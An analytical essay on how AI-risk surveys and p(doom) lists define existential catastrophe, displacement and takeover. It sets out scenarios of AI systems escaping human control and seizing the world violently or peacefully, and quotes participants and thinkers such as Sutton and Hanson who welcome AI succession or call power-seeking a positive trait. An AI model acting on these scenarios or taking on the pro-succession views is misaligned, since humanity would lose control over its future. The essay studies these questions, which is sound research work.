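The medians hardly moved during the project.

| Event by 2100 | Sceptics' median | Concerned participants' median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe (first forecast) | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe (final forecast) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI causes the death of over 60% of humans within five years | 1% | 32% |

By the end, the most worried sceptic put the probability of existential catastrophe at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group put it at 2.4%, so the two groups' forecasts did not overlap.

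Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the death of over 60% of humans to check whether sceptics expected a terrible disaster and mainly doubted that it would kill everyone. This was partly true, since the sceptics' median for 60% deaths is about eight times their median for existential catastrophe, while the concerned group's rises by little more than half. But the sceptics' median for 60% deaths is still only 1%, compared with the concerned group's 32%, and Rosenberg and colleagues rightly conclude that the two sides don't disagree mainly about whether anyone would survive.

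The sceptics' reasons for separating mass death from extinction matter more for the question of takeover. Some were practical. Ike thought an all-out nuclear war would very probably kill 60% of people but was unlikely to kill 99.99%. Others concerned a powerful AI system's goals. Kim argued that a more powerful AI system has less need to exterminate people, while a weaker one is more likely to fail if it tries. This is a good reason to doubt extinction but not takeover, because an AI system so powerful that people pose no threat to it has already taken control.

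Flint, another sceptic, thought AI was much more likely to subjugate people, or kill large numbers through carelessness, than to exterminate them. In Flint's view, an AI system seeking control of resources would treat people as a resource too. Flint put the chance of existential catastrophe at about 1%. Flint's comments don't suggest that subjugation would be acceptable, but the definition doesn't count it if enough people survive and the economy keeps running, which partly explains the low figure.

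The same thing happened on the concerned side. One participant lowered their forecast of existential catastrophe from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but humans don't immediately die out, for example because the AI keeps some people alive to trade with distant aliens. They tentatively gave takeover without extinction a 10% chance, so the two final figures add up to the original 65%. The participant had mostly moved probability to an outcome that the question doesn't count, though the headline forecast alone would suggest they had become less worried about AI.

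### Bad outcomes over the next thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the institute also ran a survey on a wider range of outcomes. It asked for the probability that one of six bad outcomes would happen in each of three periods, assuming that nothing other than AI causes extinction first:

- People deliberately use powerful AI to cause extinction.
- Powerful AI deliberately causes extinction.
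- Powerful AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect.
- Powerful AI, or people using it, reduces the population to below half its 2023 level without causing extinction.
- Median well-being falls below 4 out of 10, mainly because people use AI to do great harm, for instance by building a surveillance state.
- Median well-being falls below 4 out of 10, mainly because of AI itself, without people intending it.

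"Powerful AI" here means AI that outperforms humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The well-being score is the average rating that people in the median country give their own lives. For 2020 to 2022, the median country was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

| Period | Sceptics' median | Concerned participants' median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
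| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of the six in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

Subtracting the last row from 100% gives the figures in the study's abstract, a 30% chance of a bad outcome according to the sceptics and 40% according to the concerned group. (The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to almost 40%, because medians of separate answers need not sum to the median of the total.) The two groups' forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 differ by a factor of more than 150, but they nearly agree about the next millennium, so they disagree mostly about when the danger will come.

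The well-being threshold covers some of the dystopias that the main definition omits. Respondents don't have to decide what counts as dystopian, but the designers' judgment replaces theirs. If people live under permanent AI rule and rate their lives 7 out of 10, their situation counts as none of the six outcomes, even if a respondent would consider it a catastrophe.

The survey's most favourable outcome also leaves open who is in charge. It describes a world with widely used powerful AI, median well-being above 8 out of 10, and no great loss of population. The concerned group gave this a median probability of 38%, compared with the sceptics' 13.5%. (The sceptics gave more weight to futures in which people build powerful AI but don't use it widely, with a median of 20.4% against the concerned group's 4%.) Some of the 38% could be for futures in which people live well under AI systems they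 can never remove.

### When will AI displace humans?

Only one question in the long-term survey dealt directly with power. Participants had to name the year, if any, by which they expected to agree both that AI has displaced humans as "the primary force" shaping the future and that it is at least as powerful, compared with humans, as humans were "relative to other species in 2023".

The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics answered "Never", which Rosenberg and colleagues take to mean that they gave displacement less than a 50% chance of ever happening. One person in each group skipped the question. Since the sceptics' median was 2450, at least five of the ten sceptics who answered must have named that year or an earlier one.

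According to a footnote to the question, not every participant would necessarily see displacement as negative, and according to the results, some participants said they did not. Neither passage gives the number of these participants or the group they belonged to.

The sceptics' written comments are more informative. One sceptic, to whom the study gives no alias, wrote that once AI is vastly superintelligent, "of course it will take power", and would be very surprised, and in most situations upset, if it did not. They expected such a system to have at least somewhat pro-human values, because it would learn from human data and descend from earlier AI systems that had done the same. This sceptic regarded AI taking power as close to certain, given sufficiently advanced AI, yet belonged to a group whose median estimate of the risk by 2100 was 0.12%.

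This person isn't necessarily a successionist, because their approval depends on a forecast that AI will care about people. Evidence that it won't could make them very worried. Dean, another sceptic, came closer to welcoming AI power for its own sake. In a debate about whether AI systems would seek power regardless of their goals, Dean wrote that power-seeking tendencies would be positive attributes in a general AI, contributing to its "liveliness and sentience".

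The medians also imply that displacement and disaster can come apart. Take a hypothetical person who gave the sceptics' median answer to every question. They consider displacement by 2450 at least 50% likely but give only a 30% chance to any of the six bad outcomes by 3023. Even if every bad outcome happened in a world where AI had displaced humans,

P(displacement and none of the six) ≥ 50% − 30% = 20%

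The same subtraction works for the concerned group. Someone with its median answers gives displacement by 2045 at least a 50% chance and existential catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance, which leaves at least a 30% chance of displacement without existential catastrophe. (Possibly no participant gave all the median answers.) So, going by median answers, the concerned group, like the sceptics, expects AI to become the dominant force but reports a much lower risk of catastrophe.

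A relaxed attitude to displacement is not the main reason for the sceptics' low forecasts, though. Someone who expects displacement in 2450 can be horrified by it and still give a very low risk for 2100. James, a sceptic, said that his or her view of the risk would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. The sceptics' median forecast for the six bad outcomes also rose from 7.6% before 2100 to 20% for the period after 2200, which is hard to reconcile with a general belief that powerful AI will be harmless.

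Rosenberg and colleagues looked into why the sceptics expected displacement so late, when their median probability of powerful AI by 2100 was 90%. From written comments and three follow-up calls, they found several reasons:

- Important tasks might still need people after AI can do 95% of cognitive work, much as self-driving cars have struggled with rare situations.
- Physical skills might take longer to develop than intellectual ones, a pattern called Moravec's paradox.
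- Developers might run out of useful training data.
- Cost or political decisions might prevent wide use.

All of these are reasons to expect displacement later, and none bears on how bad it would be.

When the researchers asked what would happen instead of existential catastrophe, some answers again concerned control. AI might remain a tool, or people might build powerful AI and decline to deploy it widely. Civilisation might collapse because of AI, recover, and then control AI or do without it. In two other answers, AI could displace people and the outcome could still be good. In one, AI acts on its own but shares human values, and in the other, people and AI gradually merge. The researchers note that the merger doesn't fit neatly into their questions.

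If timing explains much of the gap, the accuracy of the sceptics' timelines matters a great deal. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected this in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025. A sceptic who responded by moving their forecast for displacement from 2450 to 2060 would probably have to raise their estimate of the risk this century, even if their view of how bad displacement would be had not changed.

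People who name the same date for displacement can also disagree widely about how likely it is by another year. Two people who both name 2450 might put the chance of displacement by 2100 at 1% and 30%. The institute didn't ask for that probability or for a rating of how good or bad displacement would be, so an individual sceptic's low forecasts could mean that they expect displacement to come late, to be benign, or to leave enough survivors under AI rule that it wouldn't meet the definition of catastrophe.

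### Greenblatt's missing three quarters

In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, objected to both definitions. He found "displacement" too broad and asked whether it included people who defer to AI advisers that really represent their interests, people who slowly enhance themselves until they become artificial intelligences, or people who carefully choose AI successors to manage their resources.

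The institute conceded that its wording covers the advisers and is ambiguous about the merger. The two halves of the statement don't fit together very well. People who rely on advisers may still be able to dismiss them, whereas no other species in 2023 could have taken back power from humans, so the comparison in the second half suggests takeover. Greenblatt proposed asking instead when the gap in ability between AI and present-day humans will match the gap between humans and field mice. The institute liked the question but thought it didn't cover takeover, which some participants and early readers had wanted to explore.

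Greenblatt objected that the institute's definition of "existential catastrophe" is too narrow. He thought it covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. At that ratio, someone who gave such a catastrophe a 40% chance would report 10% to the institute. By default, he expected that the economy would grow enormously after a takeover and that whoever was in power would keep some humans around. Either condition would prevent one of the thresholds for collapse from being met.

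He described several takeovers that the definition would miss. In a violent one, AI systems escape human control and kill billions of people, or at least hundreds of millions, while seizing the world, but a reasonable number survive. The AI systems keep nearly all resources but leave humanity perhaps a billionth or a trillionth, out of slight kindness or for strategic reasons. Even a billionth of the Sun's output is about twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so the survivors could support a vast digital population if they wanted one.

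In a peaceful version, AI systems negotiate for legal rights and compete in the economy. They respect ordinary property but ignore claims such as "space belongs to all humanity." Through their work, they eventually acquire most of the world's wealth and power without killing anyone.

| Test | Violent takeover | Peaceful takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity goes extinct | No | No |
| World output stays below $1 trillion | No, it grows rapidly | No |
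| Population stays below 1 million | No | No |
| Over 60% of people die within five years | Only if about 5 billion die that fast | No |
| One of the six bad outcomes | If the population halves or well-being falls below 4 | Only if well-being falls below 4 |
| AI displaces humans | Yes | Yes |

Humanity loses control of its future in both cases. A participant who was certain that one of these two takeovers would happen, and dreaded both, could correctly answer 0% to the main question. Ord's "potential" can cover futures in which AI rules over living people. The institute replaced the word with thresholds for population and output, which removed the value judgment but also excluded many of those futures.

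World output is a particularly poor sign of an AI takeover because it measures how much an economy produces, not who controls it. The institute addressed this problem in another question in the same study, which asked whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a year by 2070 and excluded anything produced by AI outside human control. Stella, a participant in the concerned group, noticed the exclusion and reasoned that such growth would show people could control very capable AI, so Stella gave existential catastrophe a 1% chance if the growth happened and 19.8% if it didn't. Vincent, also in the concerned group, treated the growth mainly as a sign of dangerously powerful AI and gave 60% and 13.9%, respectively. The definition of existential catastrophe has no such exclusion. If it had one, a takeover that left people controlling less than $1 trillion of production a year could have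 counted as a collapse, however fast the AI economy grew.

The institute replied that its definition had captured a lot of the risk for the concerned participants in this sample, and Greenblatt acknowledged that these participants seemed to disagree with him. Their 32% probability for the death of most of humanity suggests that many of them expected a takeover to be extremely violent. But none of the other risk questions would count a takeover that left most people alive and reasonably content, so the answers can't show how likely participants thought that was. The only direct figure comes from the participant who gave 10% to takeover without extinction and 55% to existential catastrophe. For that participant, the definition omitted much less than three quarters of the risk.

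Greenblatt granted that people might disagree about whether the peaceful takeover is so bad, since everyone alive could live a full life with plenty of resources. He counted it as an existential catastrophe because humanity would lose long-run potential.

### A wording for takeover

Greenblatt suggested testing for takeover by asking whether, if AI systems "wanted to kill or torture humans, they could easily do so". The institute found this helpful and agreed that the key was to define AI control of resources and power. The test applies whether or not anyone dies or the economy grows, and it uses no evaluative words. Both takeovers in the table would meet it.

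It would also count AI systems that people had deliberately and happily put in charge. Greenblatt wanted to exclude those because he regards humanity's chosen successors as part of humanity, even if they aren't biological. So he added a second condition, that either nobody intended the AI systems in control as successors, or somebody did but the systems turned out to be "importantly misaligned". Systems would meet that description if, for example, the group that appointed them later thought it would have been much better to align them properly or to keep control. He called it unfortunate that the wording had to be so complex.

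The second condition reintroduces a value judgment, but the judgment is that of a particular group, so observers could in principle find out what it is. It is less clear whose judgment should count. If a company handed the world to AI systems it had designed and never regretted it, while nearly everyone else did, the example would not settle whether this was a catastrophe.

A question meant only to find out how likely people think takeover is can use the first condition without the second. In its plans for further research, the Forecasting Research Institute worries that its definition of takeover "may not match people's intuitions about what AI futures are good or bad". That mismatch would be a defect in a forecast of existential catastrophe, but it is an advantage in a question about takeover, because a successionist and someone who dreads AI rule could give the same probability.

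## Surveys of AI safety researchers that ask about the lost value of the future

The Forecasting Research Institute removed words about value from its main question, and its thresholds then failed to cover many futures in which AI systems rule over living people. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger had instead asked people who work on long-term risks from AI directly about the value of the future. Bensinger works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make highly capable AI safe.

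The two questions in Bensinger's *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021) differ only in the cause they give for the same outcome. Both begin "How likely do you think it is" and describe an "overall value of the future" that "will be drastically less than it could have been".

| | "As a result of ..." | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" | 20% | About 30% |
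| Question 2 | "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended" | 30% | About 40% |

The survey went to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, two university research centres and the funder Open Philanthropy, and to some who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied. All of them had chosen to work on AI risk, so we can learn little about AI researchers in general from their answers.

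Respondents disagreed widely. One answered 2% to both questions, and another answered 98% and 96%. Answers also varied by employer. The mean answer to question 2 was 80% among the few respondents who said they worked at MIRI, and about 21% among those at OpenAI. Even people who knew the field well found the results hard to predict. In *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, Bensinger published the questions early and invited readers to guess the answers. A commenter later scored six readers' guesses and found that five had put the median for question 1 too low.

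### Why Bensinger asked about value

Bensinger considered asking about "existential risk", but worried that some people would take this to mean extinction, as he once had. Others might take it to mean losing all the value the universe could offer. So he borrowed some wording from Bostrom's definition and asked about any future in which a large amount of value is lost.

Asking about lost value covers many outcomes that "extinction" would miss. Greenblatt's peaceful takeover, in which AI systems gradually earn most of the world's wealth and nobody dies, would count for anyone who thinks humanity loses most of its potential that way. Some respondents raised cases that no threshold for deaths or economic output would detect. One imagined AI systems that shape people's preferences into something arbitrary and then satisfy them, though this respondent wasn't sure it was a central example of lost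 value. Another wondered about a drug that makes everyone happy and leaves humanity content to live as monks.

The cost is that both questions are openly evaluative, and Bensinger left each respondent to decide what is valuable.

Question 2 doesn't isolate AI takeover either. AI systems can fail to do what their deployers wanted without taking control of anything, and a dictator could ruin the future with AI systems that obey perfectly. One respondent pointed out that deployers may want bad things, in which case the future could be better if AI systems disobeyed.

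Three respondents said how their answer to question 2 would change if they read it differently:

- One answered 56% by reading "not doing what the people deploying them wanted" as "doing things that are systematically bad". Taken literally, the same question got 38%.
- One answered 50% but gave about 15% on a narrower reading. The wider one included futures in which nobody ever builds advanced AI, because humanity might need it to achieve anything close to the best.
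- One answered 96%, but thought 85% might be right if disasters caused by deployers who didn't care what happened were not "unintended".

None of the three had changed their mind about what would happen. A fourth respondent, who answered 20% to both questions, found "drastically less than it could have been" confusing because it could mean that the future is far better than the present but well short of what was possible, or that we destroy the world. This respondent tried to "split the difference", so the 20% is not their estimate for either meaning.

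A commenter on Bensinger's post wondered whether some of the highest answers were conditional probabilities, estimating how likely a loss of value would be if safety research turned out to be insufficient. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that research will be insufficient, and a 90% chance of a drastic loss if it is, should answer 45% to question 1 but might write 90%. Another commenter replied that they knew at least one person in the field who did give probabilities that high.

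### How the same forecast can produce 5% and 80%

Suppose two people answer question 2 and agree completely about what AI systems will do. They expect one of three futures. In the first two, AI systems don't do what their deployers wanted, and both people think whatever these systems do for themselves is worthless.

| Future | Probability, according to both | Value to the first person | Value to the second person |
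|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems kill everyone | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| AI systems take the rest of the universe, and people flourish in the Solar System | 75% | 98 | Almost 0 |
| AI systems do what people wanted, and people flourish across many galaxies | 20% | 100 | 100 |

The first person thinks that a safe and happy civilisation around one star is nearly as good as the future can be, and that filling more galaxies would add little. The second thinks each additional good life adds as much value as the last, so the best achievable future contains as many good lives as the universe can support. On this view, a civilisation confined to the Solar System would achieve only a tiny fraction of the possible value.

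The first person counts only the first row as a drastic loss and answers 5%, while the second counts the first two rows and answers 80%. Because they already agree about AI, better evidence about it would not bring their answers closer together.

*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by Forethought, a research group that studies how to make the future go well, defines a "mostly-great" future as one that achieves at least 50% of the value of the best feasible future, and a "near-best" future as one that achieves at least 90%. By these definitions, the first person would rate the middle row near-best, while the second wouldn't even rate it mostly-great.

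But the second person may think life in the middle row would be wonderful. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* includes a warning that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one need not be barren or hollow. Our own world without any harm or pain might also achieve only a tiny fraction of the possible value. An answer of 80% could therefore come from someone who expects most people's lives to go extremely well, but a newspaper would probably report it as an 80% chance of catastrophe.

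A successionist might have the same forecast but think the AI systems' own lives would be as valuable as human ones. If those systems flourish across many galaxies in the first two rows, this person would think almost nothing is lost, even in the row where everyone dies. They could honestly answer close to 0% while believing there is an 80% chance that AI systems take nearly everything.

### How much loss is "drastic"?

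A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Bensinger's post suspected that disagreements of this kind were affecting the answers. The commenter argued that if a question asks whether humanity will fall short of its maximum potential, the probability should be especially high, because people are unlikely to set things up perfectly and small early differences could have huge effects. The commenter suggested that this might be an underappreciated source of disagreement between researchers, and that some of the disagreement might be about values.

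Bensinger replied that he had deliberately avoided the phrase "less than maximum potential". He wrote that losing one galaxy would not be an existential catastrophe, because it is such a small part of what humanity could reach, but that losing 10% of all reachable galaxies clearly would be.

This deals with the worry about perfection but not the one about values. Bensinger's example assumes that losing a tenth of the galaxies means losing roughly a tenth of the value. The second person in the table would agree, but the first would think very little value had been lost.

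Other commenters were surprised that 10% could count as drastic. One quoted Ord, who writes that an existential catastrophe destroys "the greater part of our potential" and leaves very little. Bensinger found it odd to exclude a loss of 40%, but after checking Bostrom's later writing he concluded that Bostrom's idea of existential risk was closer to Ord's than to his own. He suggested that he should perhaps use a new term, "hyperastronomical catastrophe", for losses of 5% or more. Bensinger and the question's readers evidently used very different thresholds.

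Bensinger left the threshold vague because he thought it would rarely matter. If a failure with advanced AI almost always destroys at least 98% of the future's value, it makes no difference whether "drastically" means a loss of 50% or 80%. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses a general version of this assumption, called dichotomy, that likely futures are either extremely good or comparatively worthless. The essay argues against treating existential risk as the only priority, but accepts that dichotomy would justify doing so.

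Dichotomy would make the exact threshold unimportant, but the answers still wouldn't be comparable. Both people in the table consider each future either extremely good or nearly worthless, but they disagree about which group the middle one belongs in.

Bensinger said that if he ran the survey again he would probably specify a number. One commenter suggested asking about several, from a 1% loss to a 99% loss. In the example, both people would answer 80% about losses of more than 1%, since even the first person thinks the middle future loses 2%. At 10%, 50%, 90% or 99%, they would be back to 5% and 80%. The same commenter also proposed asking what fraction of the future's value people expect to lose. For the first person,

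Expected loss = 0.05 × 100% + 0.75 × 2% = 6.5%

and for the second it is about 80%. A number makes the question more precise, but each person still measures the loss by their own values.

### Two earlier surveys of "existential catastrophe"

Müller and Bostrom conducted their expert poll in 2012 and 2013, and 170 people responded. It offered the same five kinds of impact that AI Impacts later used, except that the worst was "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" and did not give extinction as an example. Respondents gave this option a mean probability of 18%. The mean was 24% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence and 8% among the most cited AI researchers.

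A much older poll came closer to asking about an event. According to a passage that Müller and Bostrom quote, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972. One question was about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it called the risk "negligible", and most of the others called it "substantial". The word "risk" suggests that a takeover would be bad, but a respondent who welcomed a takeover could still have said how likely it was.

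In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The survey used Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, which refers to "desirable future development". The median estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%. Individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*.

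Their definition also covered futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. When a reader asked whether this combined the risk of too much AI with the risk of too little, one of the organisers confirmed that it did and said they should have made this clear in the instructions. Someone who thinks takeover is impossible could therefore still report a high existential risk from AI, if their main fear is that governments will ban advanced AI forever and so prevent humanity from settling space.

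The Astral Codex Ten post describes the 10% as the probability that "unaligned AI will result in human extinction", but the question didn't require the AI to be unaligned or anyone to die.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's question covers deliberate misuse as well as AI systems that go against their deployers' intentions, so it should have produced higher answers than Bensinger's question 2. But its mean answer was 23%, compared with about 40% for Bensinger's. One of the organisers suggested that "drastically less than it could have been" sounds more likely than "existential catastrophe", even though the two phrases are supposed to mean much the same. Bensinger noted that Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's earlier survey made people choose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which might have made low answers seem normal.

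Bensinger's survey also had more respondents from MIRI. Excluding them and everyone who gave no affiliation only lowers his mean to 28% and his median to 26%. That mean is not far from the earlier survey's, but the median is still more than twice as high. Wording may explain some of the remaining difference, but the surveys also had different samples and answer formats, so we can't tell how much.

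### What AI safety leaders expected in 2026

The most recent figures for this community come from February 2026, shortly before the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers in the field. The organisers asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and nine were 70% or more.

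This question names an event, or rather two, and does not ask whether either would be bad. It even drops the word "severe" from the AI Impacts wording. But in their written comments some respondents put value back in:

- One interpreted disempowerment as a future in which humanity has lost control and few or none of its values survive. This respondent excluded a successor species that people deliberately empower and that keeps many of our values, even if AI systems make the decisions.
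- One did not count a future as disempowerment if what people would want on reflection still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone.
- One gave extinction less than 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad.

Suppose the first and third of these respondents both saw a 30% chance that people would deliberately hand power to AI systems that share many human values. The third could count the full 30% in their answer, while the first would count none of it. Another respondent asked how much control most of us have over our time even today.

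The organisers presented the results as "existential risk estimates", although they also reported some respondents' caveat that permanent disempowerment is not necessarily an existential catastrophe if human values survive. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument about AI risk includes a separate probability that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. The survey has no such figure, so its 25% is an estimate of extinction or lost control that doesn't separate the kinds of lost control these leaders would regret from those they would not.

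It also can't show how much of the 25% is extinction. A commenter under the results put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35% and mostly agreed with Redwood Research's estimate that extinction is around 25% likely if AI takes over. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 9% chance of extinction through a takeover in that period.

Timing probably explains less of the disagreement here than it did among the Forecasting Research Institute's participants. The organisers also asked when there would be a 50% chance of AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2033 and the latest was 2045. Respondents who expected such AI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so the dates account for only about 6% of the variation in those estimates. People who expect transformative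 AI at around the same time must disagree about what it will do, about what counts as disempowerment, or both.

The sample was even more selective than Bensinger's. A commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their agreement with a particular group of ideas, and guessed that these ideas account for about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organisers accepted that an event about existential risk attracts people with certain views.

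Another question distinguished takeover by misaligned AI from takeover by people using AI, but it asked whether the field should devote more or fewer resources to each, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Takeover by people averaged +0.78, and takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. The lower average doesn't imply that respondents thought takeover by AI was less likely or less bad. One respondent explained that their ratings mainly reflected which problems were most neglected.

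## Published p(doom) figures and people who would not mind being replaced

Most surveys are anonymous, so readers can't check what a particular respondent meant by "disempowerment" or "extremely bad". Lists of published p(doom) figures name the person behind each number, so readers can compare it with what that person has said elsewhere.

Sizzltek wiki's *P(doom)* preserves a 2025 version of Wikipedia's list, which gives Richard Sutton's p(doom) as 0%. According to a note on the entry, Sutton rules out an existential catastrophe from AI because he "does not consider human extinction as necessarily bad".

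Other people on the list are close to zero because they think doom is very unlikely. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, appears with less than 0.01%, because he thinks an asteroid is more likely to wipe us out. The software engineer Grady Booch compares the chance of doom to the chance of all the oxygen in his room moving to one corner and suffocating him. Sutton's zero, if the note is right, instead reflects his view of whether extinction would matter, so he could keep it at zero even if he became certain that AI would kill everyone.

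The 0% figure may not be Sutton's own. The entry cites a talk he gave in Singapore in June 2025 and an interview with a journalist. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), a report on the talk, quotes Sutton calling AI an "unalloyed good" and the "inevitable next step in the development of the universe", but contains no p(doom) figure. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Sutton says, "Biological extinction, that's not the point", and adds that our understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". These remarks express his values clearly but don't give a probability. Unless Sutton gave a number during the talk, an editor probably inferred the 0% from remarks like these. Sutton is not on Wikipedia's current list.

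### What Sutton expects to happen

Sutton set out his forecast in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The argument has four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, so there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
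4. Over time, the most intelligent things around inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans" is inevitable. The lack of consensus matters to his argument because it rules out a worldwide agreement to stop. The cleverest people don't usually run governments, which is a reason to doubt his claim that intelligence brings power, but the gap between a superintelligence and a human would be much wider than that between two humans.

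He is less definite about the timing. In Singapore he suggested that superintelligent agents would take several decades, and that agents that design and replicate things without prompting would take longer. If asked about displacement by 2100, he could give a probability well below 100%.

| Question | What Sutton's remarks suggest |
|---|---|
| Will AI or augmented humans eventually take over from humans? | Yes, inevitably |
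| Will humans die out? | Possibly, with no probability given |
| Would it be bad if they did? | Not necessarily |
| Could succession turn out badly? | Yes, with no probability given |

The last row conflicts with the 0%. Sutton told Patel that possible successions could include "good outcomes as well as less good outcomes, bad outcomes". He also said that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. An AI system that seized power by force would presumably fail that test. So Sutton doesn't approve of every takeover, and his honest probability of a bad outcome would be above zero, though perhaps not by much.

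His reasons for optimism are partly moral and partly factual. On the moral side, he asks people to take the point of view of the universe, in which designed minds are a new stage after stars, planets and life. He thinks we can choose whether to see such minds as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by. He also thinks the current state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change than someone who likes things as they are.

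On the factual side, Sutton doubts that AI is as dangerous as many people fear. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) quotes him telling a conference that organisations and people who benefit from this fear are stoking it. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* links to an earlier story in which he calls doomers "out of line". In Singapore he argued that the dangers of AI come from people, and that AI systems raised in a world where cooperation makes sense will cooperate. Evidence that AI systems turn hostile whatever their surroundings should change his mind about that. It need not change his view that humanity has no special claim to the future. (He was still making the case in February 2026, when Sutton, in *The future of AI*, urged people to embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".)

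Patel agreed with all four steps of the argument and with the conclusion, but was far less relaxed about it than Sutton. He compared Sutton's openness to change with that of a Russian in the early 1900s who was unhappy with the tsar but would still have wanted to know what kind of revolution was on offer. Calling AI systems part of humanity didn't reassure him, because some future humans would be frightening too. So Patel and Sutton could give the same probability of succession but very different probabilities of doom.

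David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues that even if AI systems faithfully follow their operators' goals, competition could still push humanity into losing control of its future. This is close to Sutton's view that nobody is in a position to stop the process. But Duvenaud puts the probability of doom by 2100 at 70–80%, and defines doom as the destruction of much of what humanity values. Someone who sees Sutton's 0% and Duvenaud's 70–80% in the same column would probably assume that they expect opposite things to happen.

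### Hanson and Barnett

The economist Robin Hanson also sees AI systems as heirs, though his low p(doom) depends more on forecasts than Sutton's does. Hanson argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, but indulgent towards descendants, even very different ones. He defines a descendant as anything that an earlier thing causes to exist and that shares the earlier thing's tendencies. This includes children, people who pick up your habits and, in a weak sense, a novel you write. Because AI systems are absorbing nearly everything they can from human culture, Hanson counts them as literal descendants and expects advanced ones to be "extra worthy".

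Hanson argues that descendants are worth indulging when they inherit many of our features, need our support, are likely to spread widely, and do the least harm to other descendants. An AI system that exterminated people would do badly on the last criterion, since future human children are descendants too. Hanson's argument therefore supports a peaceful succession much more strongly than a violent one.

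Several readers of the essay objected that stretching the word "descendants" can't change what people care about. One wrote that people value particular humans, and humanity's shared capacity for experience, but seldom value descendants simply because they are descendants. Another thought that AI systems differ from us so much that they "might as well be alien invaders". The objection seems right to me about what motivates people, but Hanson has another argument that doesn't depend on the word. He asks critics what they would have expected from their other descendants without AI, and whether they had expected to control those descendants' values. If human culture would have drifted away from our values anyway, we lose less by losing control to AI than it seems.

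Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI risk and debated Hanson in July 2024, reported Hanson's p(doom) as below 1% and his own as about 50%. Much of the debate was about facts. Hanson thought AI could take a century to match people in general, and found it "not at all crazy" that people might still do some jobs better than AI in 2100. He also doubted that a small part of the world could outgrow the rest for long, as a single AI system would have to do to seize control. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his forecast that the world economy will probably enter a very rapid transition "sometime in the next few centuries". Someone who dreaded being replaced by AI could give a low p(doom) for the same reasons, at least for this century.

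Hanson's estimate also depends on the question. In an earlier exchange, he reportedly gave about a 1% chance that a small group's AI would suddenly become powerful enough to destroy the world, and thought that was enough to justify precautions. He reportedly put existential risk from AI of every kind, including computer emulations of human brains, at 1% to 50%.

There is less evidence about Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI. One critic groups him with Hanson and the economist Tyler Cowen, saying that all three expect AI systems to trade with humans under existing laws without ending human dominance, and therefore consider extinction a negligible risk. This summary comes from an opponent and includes no figure from Barnett. It also describes Hanson poorly, since he expects AI systems to inherit a great deal from us.

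Even if AI systems obey the law, people might not stay in charge, as Greenblatt's peaceful takeover scenario illustrates. Someone who expects a lawful AI economy could consistently believe that the chance of extinction is negligible and that displacement is very likely.

### One column, several questions

Most people on these lists would presumably hate to be replaced, but their numbers are hard to compare too. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gives more than 10% to human extinction within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving's 50% is conditional on somebody building superintelligence. Holden Karnofsky's "10–90%" comes from a passage about AI takeover, where he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone whose probability fell outside that range. The range covers the views he finds reasonable. An older version of the list had him at 50%. Paul Christiano, also at 50%, has published separate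 estimates for extinction and takeover.

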